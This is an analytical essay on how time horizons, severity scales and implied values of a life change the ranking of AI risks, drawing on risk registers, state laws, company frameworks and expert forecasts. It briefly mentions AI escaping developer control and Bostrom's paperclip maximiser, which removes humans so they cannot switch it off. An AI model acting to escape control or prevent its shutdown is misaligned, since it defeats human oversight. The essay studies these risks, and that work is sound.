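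Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* argues for assessing all risks over at least ten years, because a short period discourages discussion of emerging and highly uncertain ones. The government now updates its assessments several times a year, according to Professional Security's *What experts say about risks*. Frequent updates help when threats change quickly, but they don't help with choosing between projects that take a decade to produce benefits. A two-year window may suit a police force planning its shifts, but it is too short for a ministry deciding whether to build a vaccine factory.

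The UK Government classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. AI still affects the government's risk register indirectly, because officials must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. For example, AI can automate cyberattacks and make them easier to launch.

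Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a parliamentary question from February 2026 asking whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government keeps all risks in the register under review and that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk.

The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 risks. Officials judged that probabilities work less well for systemic, lasting harms, so they used workshops and scenarios instead. The chapter on AI gives no probability, impact score or end date. It warns that, in the short term, AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust in government and easier access to AI could help less skilled attackers. Its longer-term uncertainties include job losses and an AI arms race. A separate exercise for organisations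 suggests tracing the effects of a scenario up to 20 years ahead.

Leaving AI's slow effects unscored avoids inventing a yearly probability for a gradual change. But it means a minister can't compare those effects with a flood or a power cut, which do have scores.

### One model and one event at a time

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks, policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

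Frameworks typically rely on triggers rather than dates. If tests show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, the company should have stronger safeguards in place, so nobody has to predict when models will reach that point. But most frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for unidentified risks. These policies therefore do little to address the slow harms that concerned some of the Delphi experts.

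California's SB-53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish a framework, also counts only harm from a single incident in its definition of catastrophic risk. If an AI system helped thieves steal small sums from millions of people, the total loss would not meet the definition unless a court treated the thefts as one incident. A longer time horizon would make no difference, because the law never adds separate incidents together.

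Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. All 12 companies they assessed scored below 25% on this, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. A company would also need to state the period that the probability covers. Suppose a company accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe from each model and releases four models a year. If the risks are independent, it has accepted a 33% chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years, even though every model met the limit.

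### Forecasts to 2030 and 2100

Forecasters who study the largest disasters often look much further ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a lesser AI catastrophe by 2030, the estimates were 0.35% and 0.01%, respectively.

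More recent forecasts give higher figures, but for different events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | About 3% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | AI kills more than about 800 million people | By 2030 | 0.35% |
| Epidemic study, 2025 | People cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 | In 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reaches certain abilities |
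| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 survey | Dangerous AI capabilities cause more than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | By September 2030 | 21.5% |

The last figure is about 60 times the tournament specialists' estimate for 2030, but the two estimates, made three years apart, aren't directly comparable. The tournament counted only catastrophes that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the Delphi study, the threshold for deaths was 800 times lower, and financial losses or damage to democracy could also qualify. The panels differed too. Rapid progress in AI since 2022 may well have raised experts' estimates, but these surveys can't show by how much.

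The epidemic study is more comparable to the Delphi result for weapons and cyberattacks. Its estimate of 1.5% a year is equivalent to about 7% over five years. The Delphi experts estimated 21%, even though their death threshold was ten times higher. However, a cyberattack could reach their financial threshold without killing anyone.

Saeri and colleagues also compared their results with forecasts on Metaculus, citing a question about whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. They found broad agreement "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since estimates of 2% and 20% would meet it.

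Extending a five-year estimate to 2100 is no more reliable than comparing estimates that use different definitions. If the Delphi study's 5% minimum applied to every five-year period for the next 75 years, even the least dangerous of the 24 risks would have a 54% chance of causing a catastrophe. The experts didn't say whether the risk would stay constant, and people would probably change how they used AI after the first disaster.

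The tournament gives a better idea of how much a short window misses. Its definition of catastrophe includes extinction, so the specialists' estimate for extinction by 2030 should be no higher than 0.35%. At least seven-eighths of their 3% estimate therefore falls after 2030, and a survey that asked the same people about extinction only through 2030 would miss it.

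## How AI risk scales trade deaths against money and rights

In Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, experts could call a harm catastrophic if it killed more than 1 million people or cost more than $100 billion. At that boundary, one death counts as much as $100,000 in losses. Nobody intended this exchange rate, but any scale that puts different kinds of harm on the same level implies such rates, and they can change the ranking of AI risks as much as a time horizon can.

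### Ten kinds of harm on one scale

Saeri and colleagues described five levels of severity for each of ten areas of harm. They adapted the descriptions from a framework by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and from a scale by the researcher Simon Mylius. The table shows four of the ten areas.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
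|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
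| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

Each row lists harms that count as roughly equal. A data breach affecting 2 million people is severe, and so is an epidemic that kills 500,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of comparing such harms by asking how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression. Their scale already equates it with 1 to 99 casualties.

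They have a similar doubt about the top level, which groups authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can later remove, with 1 million deaths. They suggest that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million, which could easily reorder priorities. The experts gave power centralization an 18% chance of catastrophe and dangerous capabilities 21.5%. Suppose every catastrophe of the first kind is a lock-in and every one of the second kind kills 1 million people. If a lock-in is as bad as 1 million deaths, power centralization has an expected harm of 180,000 deaths, slightly below the 215,000 for dangerous capabilities. If a lock-in is as bad as 100 million deaths, the expected harm of power centralization rises to 18 million, about 84 times that of dangerous capabilities.

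None of the scale's ten areas covers harm to animals or AI systems, so these harms count for nothing unless experts adapt another column. Saeri and colleagues told experts rating AI welfare to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which the experts found difficult. The researchers therefore warn against reading the low ratings for AI welfare as a judgment that it is unimportant.

The dollar value implied for a death also varies across the scale. The substantial level starts at 1 casualty or $1 million, and the severe level at about 100 deaths or $100 million. Both thresholds imply $1 million per death. The value drops to $100,000 at the catastrophic level, because the death threshold rises 10,000-fold from the severe level while the money threshold rises only 1,000-fold.

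That last value per death would have been even lower without a late change to the scale. In the pilot version, catastrophic losses began at $10 billion, which implies $10,000 per death if the threshold for deaths was already 1 million. Saeri and colleagues raised the figure to $100 billion after testing the scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they used it. They did so because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year, and because researchers who study global catastrophes usually start at $100 billion or more. Both reasons concern how much money counts as a catastrophe, but the change also multiplied the implied value of a life by ten. It also left a gap in the scale, because the severe level ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

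### Thresholds in law and company policy

California's SB-53 has a much smaller threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of AI conduct:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
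- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or user

The law's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion imply a value of $20 million per person, with a serious injury counting as much as a death. An earlier draft, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, set the thresholds at 100 people and $1 billion, or $10 million per person. Legislators presumably halved the number of people so that the law would cover smaller disasters, but the change also doubled the implied value of a life.

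New York made the same change. Its RAISE Act, which also regulates developers of the most advanced models, had a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion when the governor signed it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text from the New York State Senate uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

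OpenAI uses two harm thresholds at once. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This wording is too loose to give an exact dollar value per person. Equating $300 billion with 3,000 people gives $100 million each, while equating $200 billion with 9,000 people gives about $22 million. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with laws such as SB-53, sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion. When OpenAI published it in May 2026, the company said that the older framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The two documents serve different purposes, and the newer one states that definitions may differ.

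For comparison, governments that weigh safety rules against their costs use a "value of a statistical life", based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the US Department of Transportation uses for 2025.

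| Threshold | People | Money | Money per person | Relative to $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi scale, catastrophic level | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 | 1/142 |
| RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million | 0.7 times |
| SB-53 and the amended RAISE Act | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's legal framework | 50 deaths | $1 billion | $20 million | 1.4 times |
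| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million | About 7 times |

The highest price is roughly 1,000 times the lowest. The state laws come fairly close to the official value, perhaps by accident, but they will eventually drift away from it because the $1 billion in the laws is fixed. The Department of Transportation adjusts its value for changes in prices and incomes, and that value has risen from $9.1 million for 2012. If it keeps growing at the same pace, it will pass $20 million in about 2035.

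The official value isn't neutral either. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed using double the adult value for children, the economist Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The Department of Transportation's figure also reflects what Americans are willing to pay, while a disaster that kills a million people could strike countries with much lower incomes. But even a tenth of that figure is 14 times the price in the Delphi scale.

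### When a threshold becomes a price

Dividing one threshold by another may misread both. An airline that rejects cabin bags heavier than 10 kg or longer than 55 cm has a separate reason for each limit and doesn't believe that a kilogram is worth 5.5 cm. Legislators may likewise have chosen 50 casualties because the public would demand an explanation for that many, and $1 billion because damage on that scale strains a state, without comparing the two.

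SB-53 counts deaths and property damage separately, so its thresholds don't set a true price of $20 million per person. If the law added the two at that rate, an incident that killed 49 people and destroyed $900 million of property would count as $1.88 billion of harm, well over the $1 billion limit. Under the actual law, it meets neither threshold.

Every risk that counts as catastrophic also triggers the same duties. Large developers must publish their frameworks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. None of these duties requires anyone to choose between lives and money. Similarly, OpenAI's severity threshold is one of five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks it most closely. Another is that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy.

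An either/or threshold implies a dollar value for each death when somebody uses it to compare harms or divide a budget. The Delphi scale does this directly, because $100 billion in losses and 1 million deaths both score 5 and go into the same average. Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. The first cuts the chance of a $100 billion fraud loss by 1 percentage point, and the second cuts the chance of an epidemic that kills 1 million people by 0.9 points. A funder who wants to prevent as many catastrophes as possible will choose the first. But if each death is valued at $14.2 million, the first project prevents $1 billion of expected harm and the second prevents about $128 billion.

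A company could run into the same problem under SB-53. Its safety team might be able to reduce either the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack or, by the same amount, the chance of an attack that kills 60 people. If its managers care only about reducing catastrophic risk as the law defines it, they would value the two options equally. They would value the same reduction in the chance of an attack that kills 60,000 no more highly, because the definition doesn't account for how far a harm exceeds the threshold.

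Such a definition also leaves out harm to rights, unless it involves death, injury or lost property. No amount of discrimination or voter suppression is catastrophic under SB-53's definition. OpenAI's legal framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, among its risks. But the company doesn't yet estimate its probability or severity, as it does for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and says that monitoring after release may work better for manipulation. That may be sensible, but it leaves the company without a figure to compare with those for the other three risks.

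Published thresholds at least let outsiders work out the trade-off they imply and object to it. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit limit still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, and that this implicit limit is hard for outsiders to examine.

### Why the average severity misleads

To get the mean severity of a risk, Saeri and colleagues numbered the five levels 1 to 5 and averaged them, weighting each level by the probability that the experts gave it:

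mean severity = Σ (level × probability of that level)

A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm has a mean severity of 3. So does a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. If the harm is deaths, the first risk kills at most 99 people, while the second has an expected toll of at least 500,000, more than 5,000 times as many.

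The average can also rank risks in the wrong order. A risk certain to kill 100 people reaches the severe level and scores 4, which places it above the risk with the expected toll of 500,000.

The problem is that averaging treats the steps between levels as equal. On a scale from 1 to 5, catastrophic is four steps above negligible and substantial is two, so the average assumes that a catastrophe is exactly twice as bad as a substantial harm. The level descriptions imply that it is at least 10,000 times as bad in deaths and 1,000 times as bad in money. Averaging the levels is a bit like averaging the number of digits in two numbers, since 1 and 1,000,000 have four digits on average but their average is about 500,000.

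In the published results, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity of 3.49, but the chance of catastrophe is 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second. The mean also understates the effect of safety measures. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of each risk by about half a point or less, but they nearly halved the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities.

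Saeri and colleagues publish the chance of catastrophe beside the mean, so readers can avoid the worst of the problem. An analyst could go further and replace each level with a number of deaths, but the top level runs from 1 million deaths to human extinction. If every catastrophe from dangerous capabilities killed exactly 1 million people, the expected toll would be 215,000. If one in a thousand of those catastrophes instead killed all 8 billion people, the expected toll would be about 1.9 million, nine times as high. The result would depend mainly on how likely a catastrophe is to kill everyone, which respondents were not asked to estimate.

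### Using only the order

Some researchers try to avoid these numbers by using only the order of the levels. Their reasoning is that people can often agree that one harm is worse than another without agreeing on how much worse. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, developed a method of this kind for ranking types of AI harm. It works in four steps:

1. Experts label reported incidents by the type of harm and the group harmed. Vei and colleagues used 816 such annotations from AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies.
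2. The user of the method ranks the groups by how serious it is to harm them. In the example, artists and content creators rank 1st, the lowest, workers 5th, vulnerable groups 7th, government 8th and the general public 9th.
3. For each type of harm, the analyst calculates the share of annotations that fall on each group.
4. The analyst plots each group's rank against the running total of these shares. The area under the curve is the score, from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the harm falls more on the highest-ranked groups.

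The order of the groups is only an illustration, and Vei and colleagues invite users to replace it. They also calculated the lowest and highest scores each type of harm could get across all possible orders.

| Type of harm | Score | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
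| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Political and economic harms rank ahead of physical ones. Vei and colleagues tested this ranking by randomly swapping neighbouring groups up to five times, and it barely changed, so small disagreements about the order don't matter much. Larger disagreements could matter, since political harms can score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86.

The method scores harms by who was harmed and ignores how badly, so a minor harm to the general public raises a score more than the death of a worker. It also ignores how often a harm occurs, because it uses only shares. Human rights and civil liberties had the most annotations, including 40 for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but scored well below political and economic harms.

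The method doesn't fully escape the averaging problem either. The area under the curve simplifies to:

score = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ number of groups

The curve in the plot rises by the same amount for each group, so the score is an average of equally spaced ranks. Applied to the five Delphi levels, it would give 0.5 to both the certain substantial harm and the gamble between negligible and catastrophic harm. The user never has to state how far apart the groups are, as Vei and colleagues say, but the formula treats those distances as equal.

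A comparison that uses only the order of the levels would call one risk worse than another if the first were at least as likely to reach every level and more likely to reach at least one. Economists call this stochastic dominance. The result doesn't depend on how the levels are numbered, as long as worse levels get higher numbers. But this method leaves many pairs unranked. The certain substantial harm is more likely to reach level 3, and the gamble is more likely to reach level 5, so neither dominates.

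To choose between those two, a funder again needs some judgment of how large the harms are, but a rough one is enough. If negligible harm counts as zero, the gamble is worse whenever a catastrophe is more than twice as bad as a substantial harm. A funder who can't put a dollar value on a life can still be sure that a million deaths are more than twice as bad as 99.

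## A worked ranking of three AI harms at different horizons

This example uses three illustrative harms, with sizes invented to show how the time horizon affects their ranking. All three consist of deaths, so they can be ranked without weighing one kind of harm against another.

- **Harm A is ongoing.** It kills 1,000 people every year.
- **Harm B accumulates.** It starts from nothing, and its yearly toll grows by 120 deaths each year. By year H it has killed 60H² people.
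- **Harm C is sudden.** It cannot happen for five years, because AI is not yet capable enough. After that, each year brings a 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people, or 10,000 expected deaths a year.

| Horizon | Harm A | Harm B | Harm C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2,000 | 240 | 0 | A |
| 5 years | 5,000 | 1,500 | 0 | A |
| 10 years | 10,000 | 6,000 | 50,000 | C |
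| 20 years | 20,000 | 24,000 | 150,000 | C |
| 100 years | 100,000 | 600,000 | 950,000 | C |
| 200 years | 200,000 | 2,400,000 | 1,950,000 | B |

Harm C overtakes Harm A after about 5.6 years, and Harm B overtakes Harm C after about 161 years. A funder who extends the horizon from five years to six therefore moves Harm C from last place to first, while extending it from ten years to a hundred leaves Harm C first.

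The table counts every death equally, whatever the victim's age, and ignores injuries, lost money and lost rights. It assumes that the three harms don't affect each other, that nobody gets better at preventing them, and that the same trends hold for two centuries, by which time Harm B kills 24,000 people a year. Its figures for Harm C are averages over all possible futures, although there is a 99.5% chance that Harm C kills nobody in the first ten years and a 91% chance that it kills nobody in the first hundred.

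Projects to reduce these harms may also rank differently from the harms themselves. Over ten years, Harm C is five times as large as Harm A, but if the same money could either halve Harm A or cut Harm C by 1%, halving Harm A would save 5,000 lives and cutting Harm C would save 500.

### How the invented sizes compare with current figures

Air pollution from data centres is one of the few steady AI harms with estimated death tolls. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that US data centres caused 433 deaths in 2023, with a range of 320 to 546. It uses a US Environmental Protection Agency model that follows pollutants from power plants and backup generators to the counties downwind. *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a model of the electricity grid with a more detailed model of atmospheric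 chemistry. It estimates 513 deaths from fine particles and 137 from ozone in the same year.

Those deaths come from all computing in data centres, including email, banking and video. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, provisionally attributes 15% of data centres' energy use to AI. Applying that share to the two estimates for 2023 gives 65 to 100 deaths, at most about a tenth of Harm A. The comparison covers one country and one cause of death, and people use far more AI now than in 2023.

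The same pollution also closely resembles Harm B. Han and colleagues project 705 deaths in 2028 if data centres grow slowly and 1,262 if they grow fast, which means between 54 and 166 more deaths each year than the year before, a range that includes Harm B's 120. Muller expects planned data centres to raise electricity use and the resulting damage by up to 85% in the near term. Whether an assessor treats a harm as ongoing or accumulating can therefore depend on the years they look at, and a five-year building boom doesn't justify projecting the same growth to year 200.

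*OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (OECD, 2025) reports that seven lawsuits in California allege that ChatGPT caused or contributed to harms including four suicides. An incident database can list cases like these, which involve identifiable people, but it can't list a pollution death because nobody can tell which of the people who died downwind would have lived without the pollution.

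Fraud is the best-documented financial harm. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses from 22,364 AI-related complaints at $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses reported to the bureau's internet crime centre. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports that earlier editions gave no such figure, so there is no trend yet. The true number is probably higher, because many victims never report a fraud and the FBI notes that many don't realise AI was involved. Investment scams cost people more than $8 billion, but victims mentioned AI in cases worth only $632 million.

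How this compares with Harm A depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, $893 million is equivalent to 63 deaths. At the $100,000 implied by the top level of the Delphi scale, it is equivalent to about 8,900 deaths, nearly nine times Harm A.

Figures for present harm can contain a time horizon too. Muller estimates that the electricity data centres used in 2025 caused $24.6 billion of damage, of which about $3.7 billion came from AI. Roughly four-fifths of the $24.6 billion is climate damage, which people will suffer over many decades. When Muller values a tonne of carbon dioxide at $50 instead of $190, the total falls to $9.9 billion.

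Nothing like Harm C has happened, so there is no record to check it against. Its 10,000 expected deaths a year are close to the 12,000 estimated in the Centre for the Governance of AI's bioterrorism report, but experts' estimates of such disasters differ widely. The next table shows how much errors in the sizes would matter.

| Change to the example | Which harm leads |
|---|---|
| None | A until 5.6 years, C until 161, then B |
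| Harm A kills 100 people a year | A until 1.7 years, B until 5.2, C until 161, then B |
| Harm A kills 10,000 people a year | A until 167 years, then B |
| Harm C is ten times less likely | A until 17 years, then B |

If Harm A is ten times larger, or Harm C ten times less likely, Harm C does not rank first at any horizon. It is easy to misestimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster by a factor of ten, so people who disagree about AI priorities may be using the same horizon and differ only in their estimates of Harm C's probability.

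### The same harms with a discount rate

Suppose the assessor drops the cutoff, counts every future year, and discounts later deaths at a rate r. If the discount applies continuously, the totals have simple formulas:

A = 1,000 ÷ r

B = 120 ÷ r²

C = 10,000 × e^(−5r) ÷ r

The factor e^(−5r) reduces Harm C's total because the harm cannot start for five years. Harm B has r² in its denominator because its deaths come later on average, so lowering r raises its total much faster.

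| Discount rate | Harm A | Harm B | Harm C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,200,000 | 951,000 | B |
| 3% | 33,300 | 133,300 | 286,900 | C |
| 12% | 8,300 | 8,300 | 45,700 | C |
| 20% | 5,000 | 3,000 | 18,400 | C |
| 50% | 2,000 | 480 | 1,640 | A |

Harm B leads only at discount rates below about 1.3%. Harm C leads from there up to 46%, where a five-year delay cuts its weight to a tenth and cancels its tenfold advantage over Harm A. (With the yearly formula 1/(1 + r)^t, that rate would be 58%.) The highest default rate in the White House budget office's guidance was 10%, before 1992. Even the 12.6% that Sarofim and Giordano matched to GWP20 is far too low to put Harm A first.

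A five-year cutoff therefore reduces the count for Harm C much more than any discount rate in use does. For Harm A, a five-year cutoff and a 20% discount rate both give 5,000 deaths. But for Harm C, the cutoff gives zero, while the 20% rate gives 18,400, more than three times its figure for Harm A. An assessor who chose five years as a rough substitute for a high discount rate would give Harm C much less weight than they intended.

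### When the sudden harm is extinction

So far, the consequence window has hardly mattered, because everyone Harm C kills dies when the disaster strikes. It matters far more if the disaster could end humanity.

Harm C is small by the standards of people who study such disasters. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or 800 million people. A catastrophe is existential only if humanity never recovers from it, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) puts this in a formula:

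chance of an existential catastrophe by this route = chance of a catastrophe × (1 − chance of recovery)

Suppose that after one in every 10,000 disasters like Harm C, humanity would fail to recover and would die out. The yearly chance of extinction would then be 0.1% × 0.01%, or one in 10 million. Consider a project that can't prevent the disaster but could guarantee recovery, perhaps by storing food and seeds. Its value depends only on the extinction risk, because an ordinary Harm C would kill 10 million people with or without it.

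Assume the world has 8 billion people, each lives 80 years, and the population would stay constant without these harms. About 100 million people would then be born each year, and extinction would prevent all those births. Assume also that the population soon recovers from any loss short of extinction, so Harm A doesn't reduce the number of people born later.

| What the consequence window includes | Lives lost if extinction happens | Expected lives lost per year of risk |
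|---|---|---|
| People alive at the time | 8 billion | 800 |
| Also births over the next 100 years | 18 billion | 1,800 |
| Also births over the next 1,000 years | 108 billion | 10,800 |
| Also births over the next 10,000 years | about 1 trillion | about 100,000 |
| Also births over the next million years | about 100 trillion | about 10 million |

Harm A, at 1,000 deaths a year, ranks above extinction if only people alive at the time count. If 20 years of later births also count, the two tie, and with 10,000 years of births the expected loss from extinction is about 100 times that from Harm A. The probability of extinction is the same in every row. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when someone is never born, and this ranking depends on the answer.

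A discount rate would limit the total, as it does for any harm that continues forever. At 1% a year, all the births that extinction would prevent add up to 10 billion, the same as the total over 100 years without discounting.

This effect does not depend on the five-year delay. The table compares Harm A with the extinction risk for three event windows, assuming the disaster could strike next year.

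| Event window | Harm A | Extinction, people alive at the time | Extinction, with 1,000 years of births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2,000 | 1,600 | 21,600 |
| 10 years | 10,000 | 8,000 | 108,000 |
| 100 years | 100,000 | 80,000 | 1,080,000 |

Lengthening the event window multiplies every column by the same factor, so it never changes the ranking, but lengthening the consequence window does. The original Harm C behaves similarly but without the delay, and it leads Harm A by ten to one from the first year. People who expect dangerous AI within a year or two can therefore agree on a short event window and still disagree completely about how much extinction matters.

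"People alive at the time" is also different from people alive today, since many who would die in year 70 haven't been born yet. Suppose an assessor counts only people alive today, and their ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80. The share of victims the assessor counts falls steadily to zero over 80 years, giving totals of 40,000 deaths for Harm A, 128,000 for Harm B and 352,000 for Harm C. Harm B can't rank first for this assessor at any horizon, because it overtakes Harm C only in year 161, when everyone alive today will be dead.

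### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Extinction in a single disaster is an example of what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive existential risk, one caused by an abrupt event. The standard thought experiment is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent AI that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and removes humans because they might switch it off.

An accumulative risk reaches the same end by a different route. Kasirzadeh names three differences:

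| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing limited disruption |
| Spread | Quickly, through almost every part of society | Through particular clusters, such as finance or the news media |
| Development | Accelerates at once, with nothing to check it | Disruptions build up and weaken society until a trigger causes collapse |

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have survived the same attack. The scenario is a thought experiment rather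 than a forecast, but a ten-year horizon starting in 2026 would end four years before the blackout.

Decisive risk belongs in the Harm C column, usually with the extinction version's long consequence window. Accumulative risk starts in the Harm B column and then jumps. Suppose society absorbs every shock for 30 years while Harm B weakens it, and after that there is a 2% chance each year of a shock that causes a collapse and kills 10 million people.

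| Horizon | Harm B with a possible collapse | Harm C |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 24,000 | 150,000 |
| 30 years | 54,000 | 250,000 |
| 35 years | about 1,030,000 | 300,000 |

At a 30-year horizon the accumulative risk looks about a fifth as bad as Harm C, and at 35 years it looks more than three times as bad. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly. The comparison fits the build-up better than the timing, because warming from past emissions can be measured as it builds up, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a society is to collapse. Kasirzadeh does not date the threshold and calls for monitoring to find early signs of it.

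Both kinds of existential risk can also occur without anyone dying. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* includes a separate term in its total for outcomes that need no acute catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control over their own future. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path from AI taking over people's jobs to those people being unable to afford to live. A table of deaths would show nothing until that last stage, and would never show a lasting dictatorship that caused no deaths.

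One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread fast, but not that its damage would be permanent, and most economies recovered. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. In terms of the formula, the objection is that the chance of recovery is close to 100%. The accumulative risk would then be much less likely to be existential, but the collapse would be just as deadly.

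Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity* that scenarios like Kasirzadeh's contain only feedback that makes things worse, and so depict a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. In reality, people organise, protest, pass laws and refuse to use technologies they dislike. This criticism also applies to Harm B. It is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path allows for local recoveries, but the overall path still leads to collapse.

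If people resisted Harm B and stopped its growth in year 20, its toll would level off at 2,400 deaths a year and it would never catch up with Harm C. Harm B would have to grow for more than 83 years before its yearly toll exceeded Harm C's 10,000. It therefore leads at 200 years, and at a 1% discount rate, only if several generations fail to stop its growth.

Jedlička does not conclude that the future will be calmer than these scenarios suggest, because people who expect advanced AI might start a major social conflict and so cause a sudden break. Such a conflict could come before Harm C is possible, and a five-year horizon would count it.

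## Whether a longer horizon should change AI priorities

In the worked ranking, extending the horizon from five years to six moved the sudden disaster from last place to first. But people who argue over AI priorities rarely present their case as a choice of horizon. Some want to deal with present harms first. Others put catastrophes first because a catastrophe could kill people alive today, while longtermists do so mainly for the sake of people who do not exist yet. A longer horizon strengthens some of these positions and hardly affects others.

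### Present harms first

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud based on risk profiles created by AI systems, and its repayment demands pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* gives this as an example of harm that AI already does. Recognizing this harm requires no forecast, the victims are identifiable, and a government can prevent a repeat by changing how its own offices work.

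Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for concentrating on harms like this. They write on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how algorithms affect society. They say they take long-term risks seriously too, but they object to giving hypothetical superintelligent systems most of the attention and to letting calculations about such systems override everything else.

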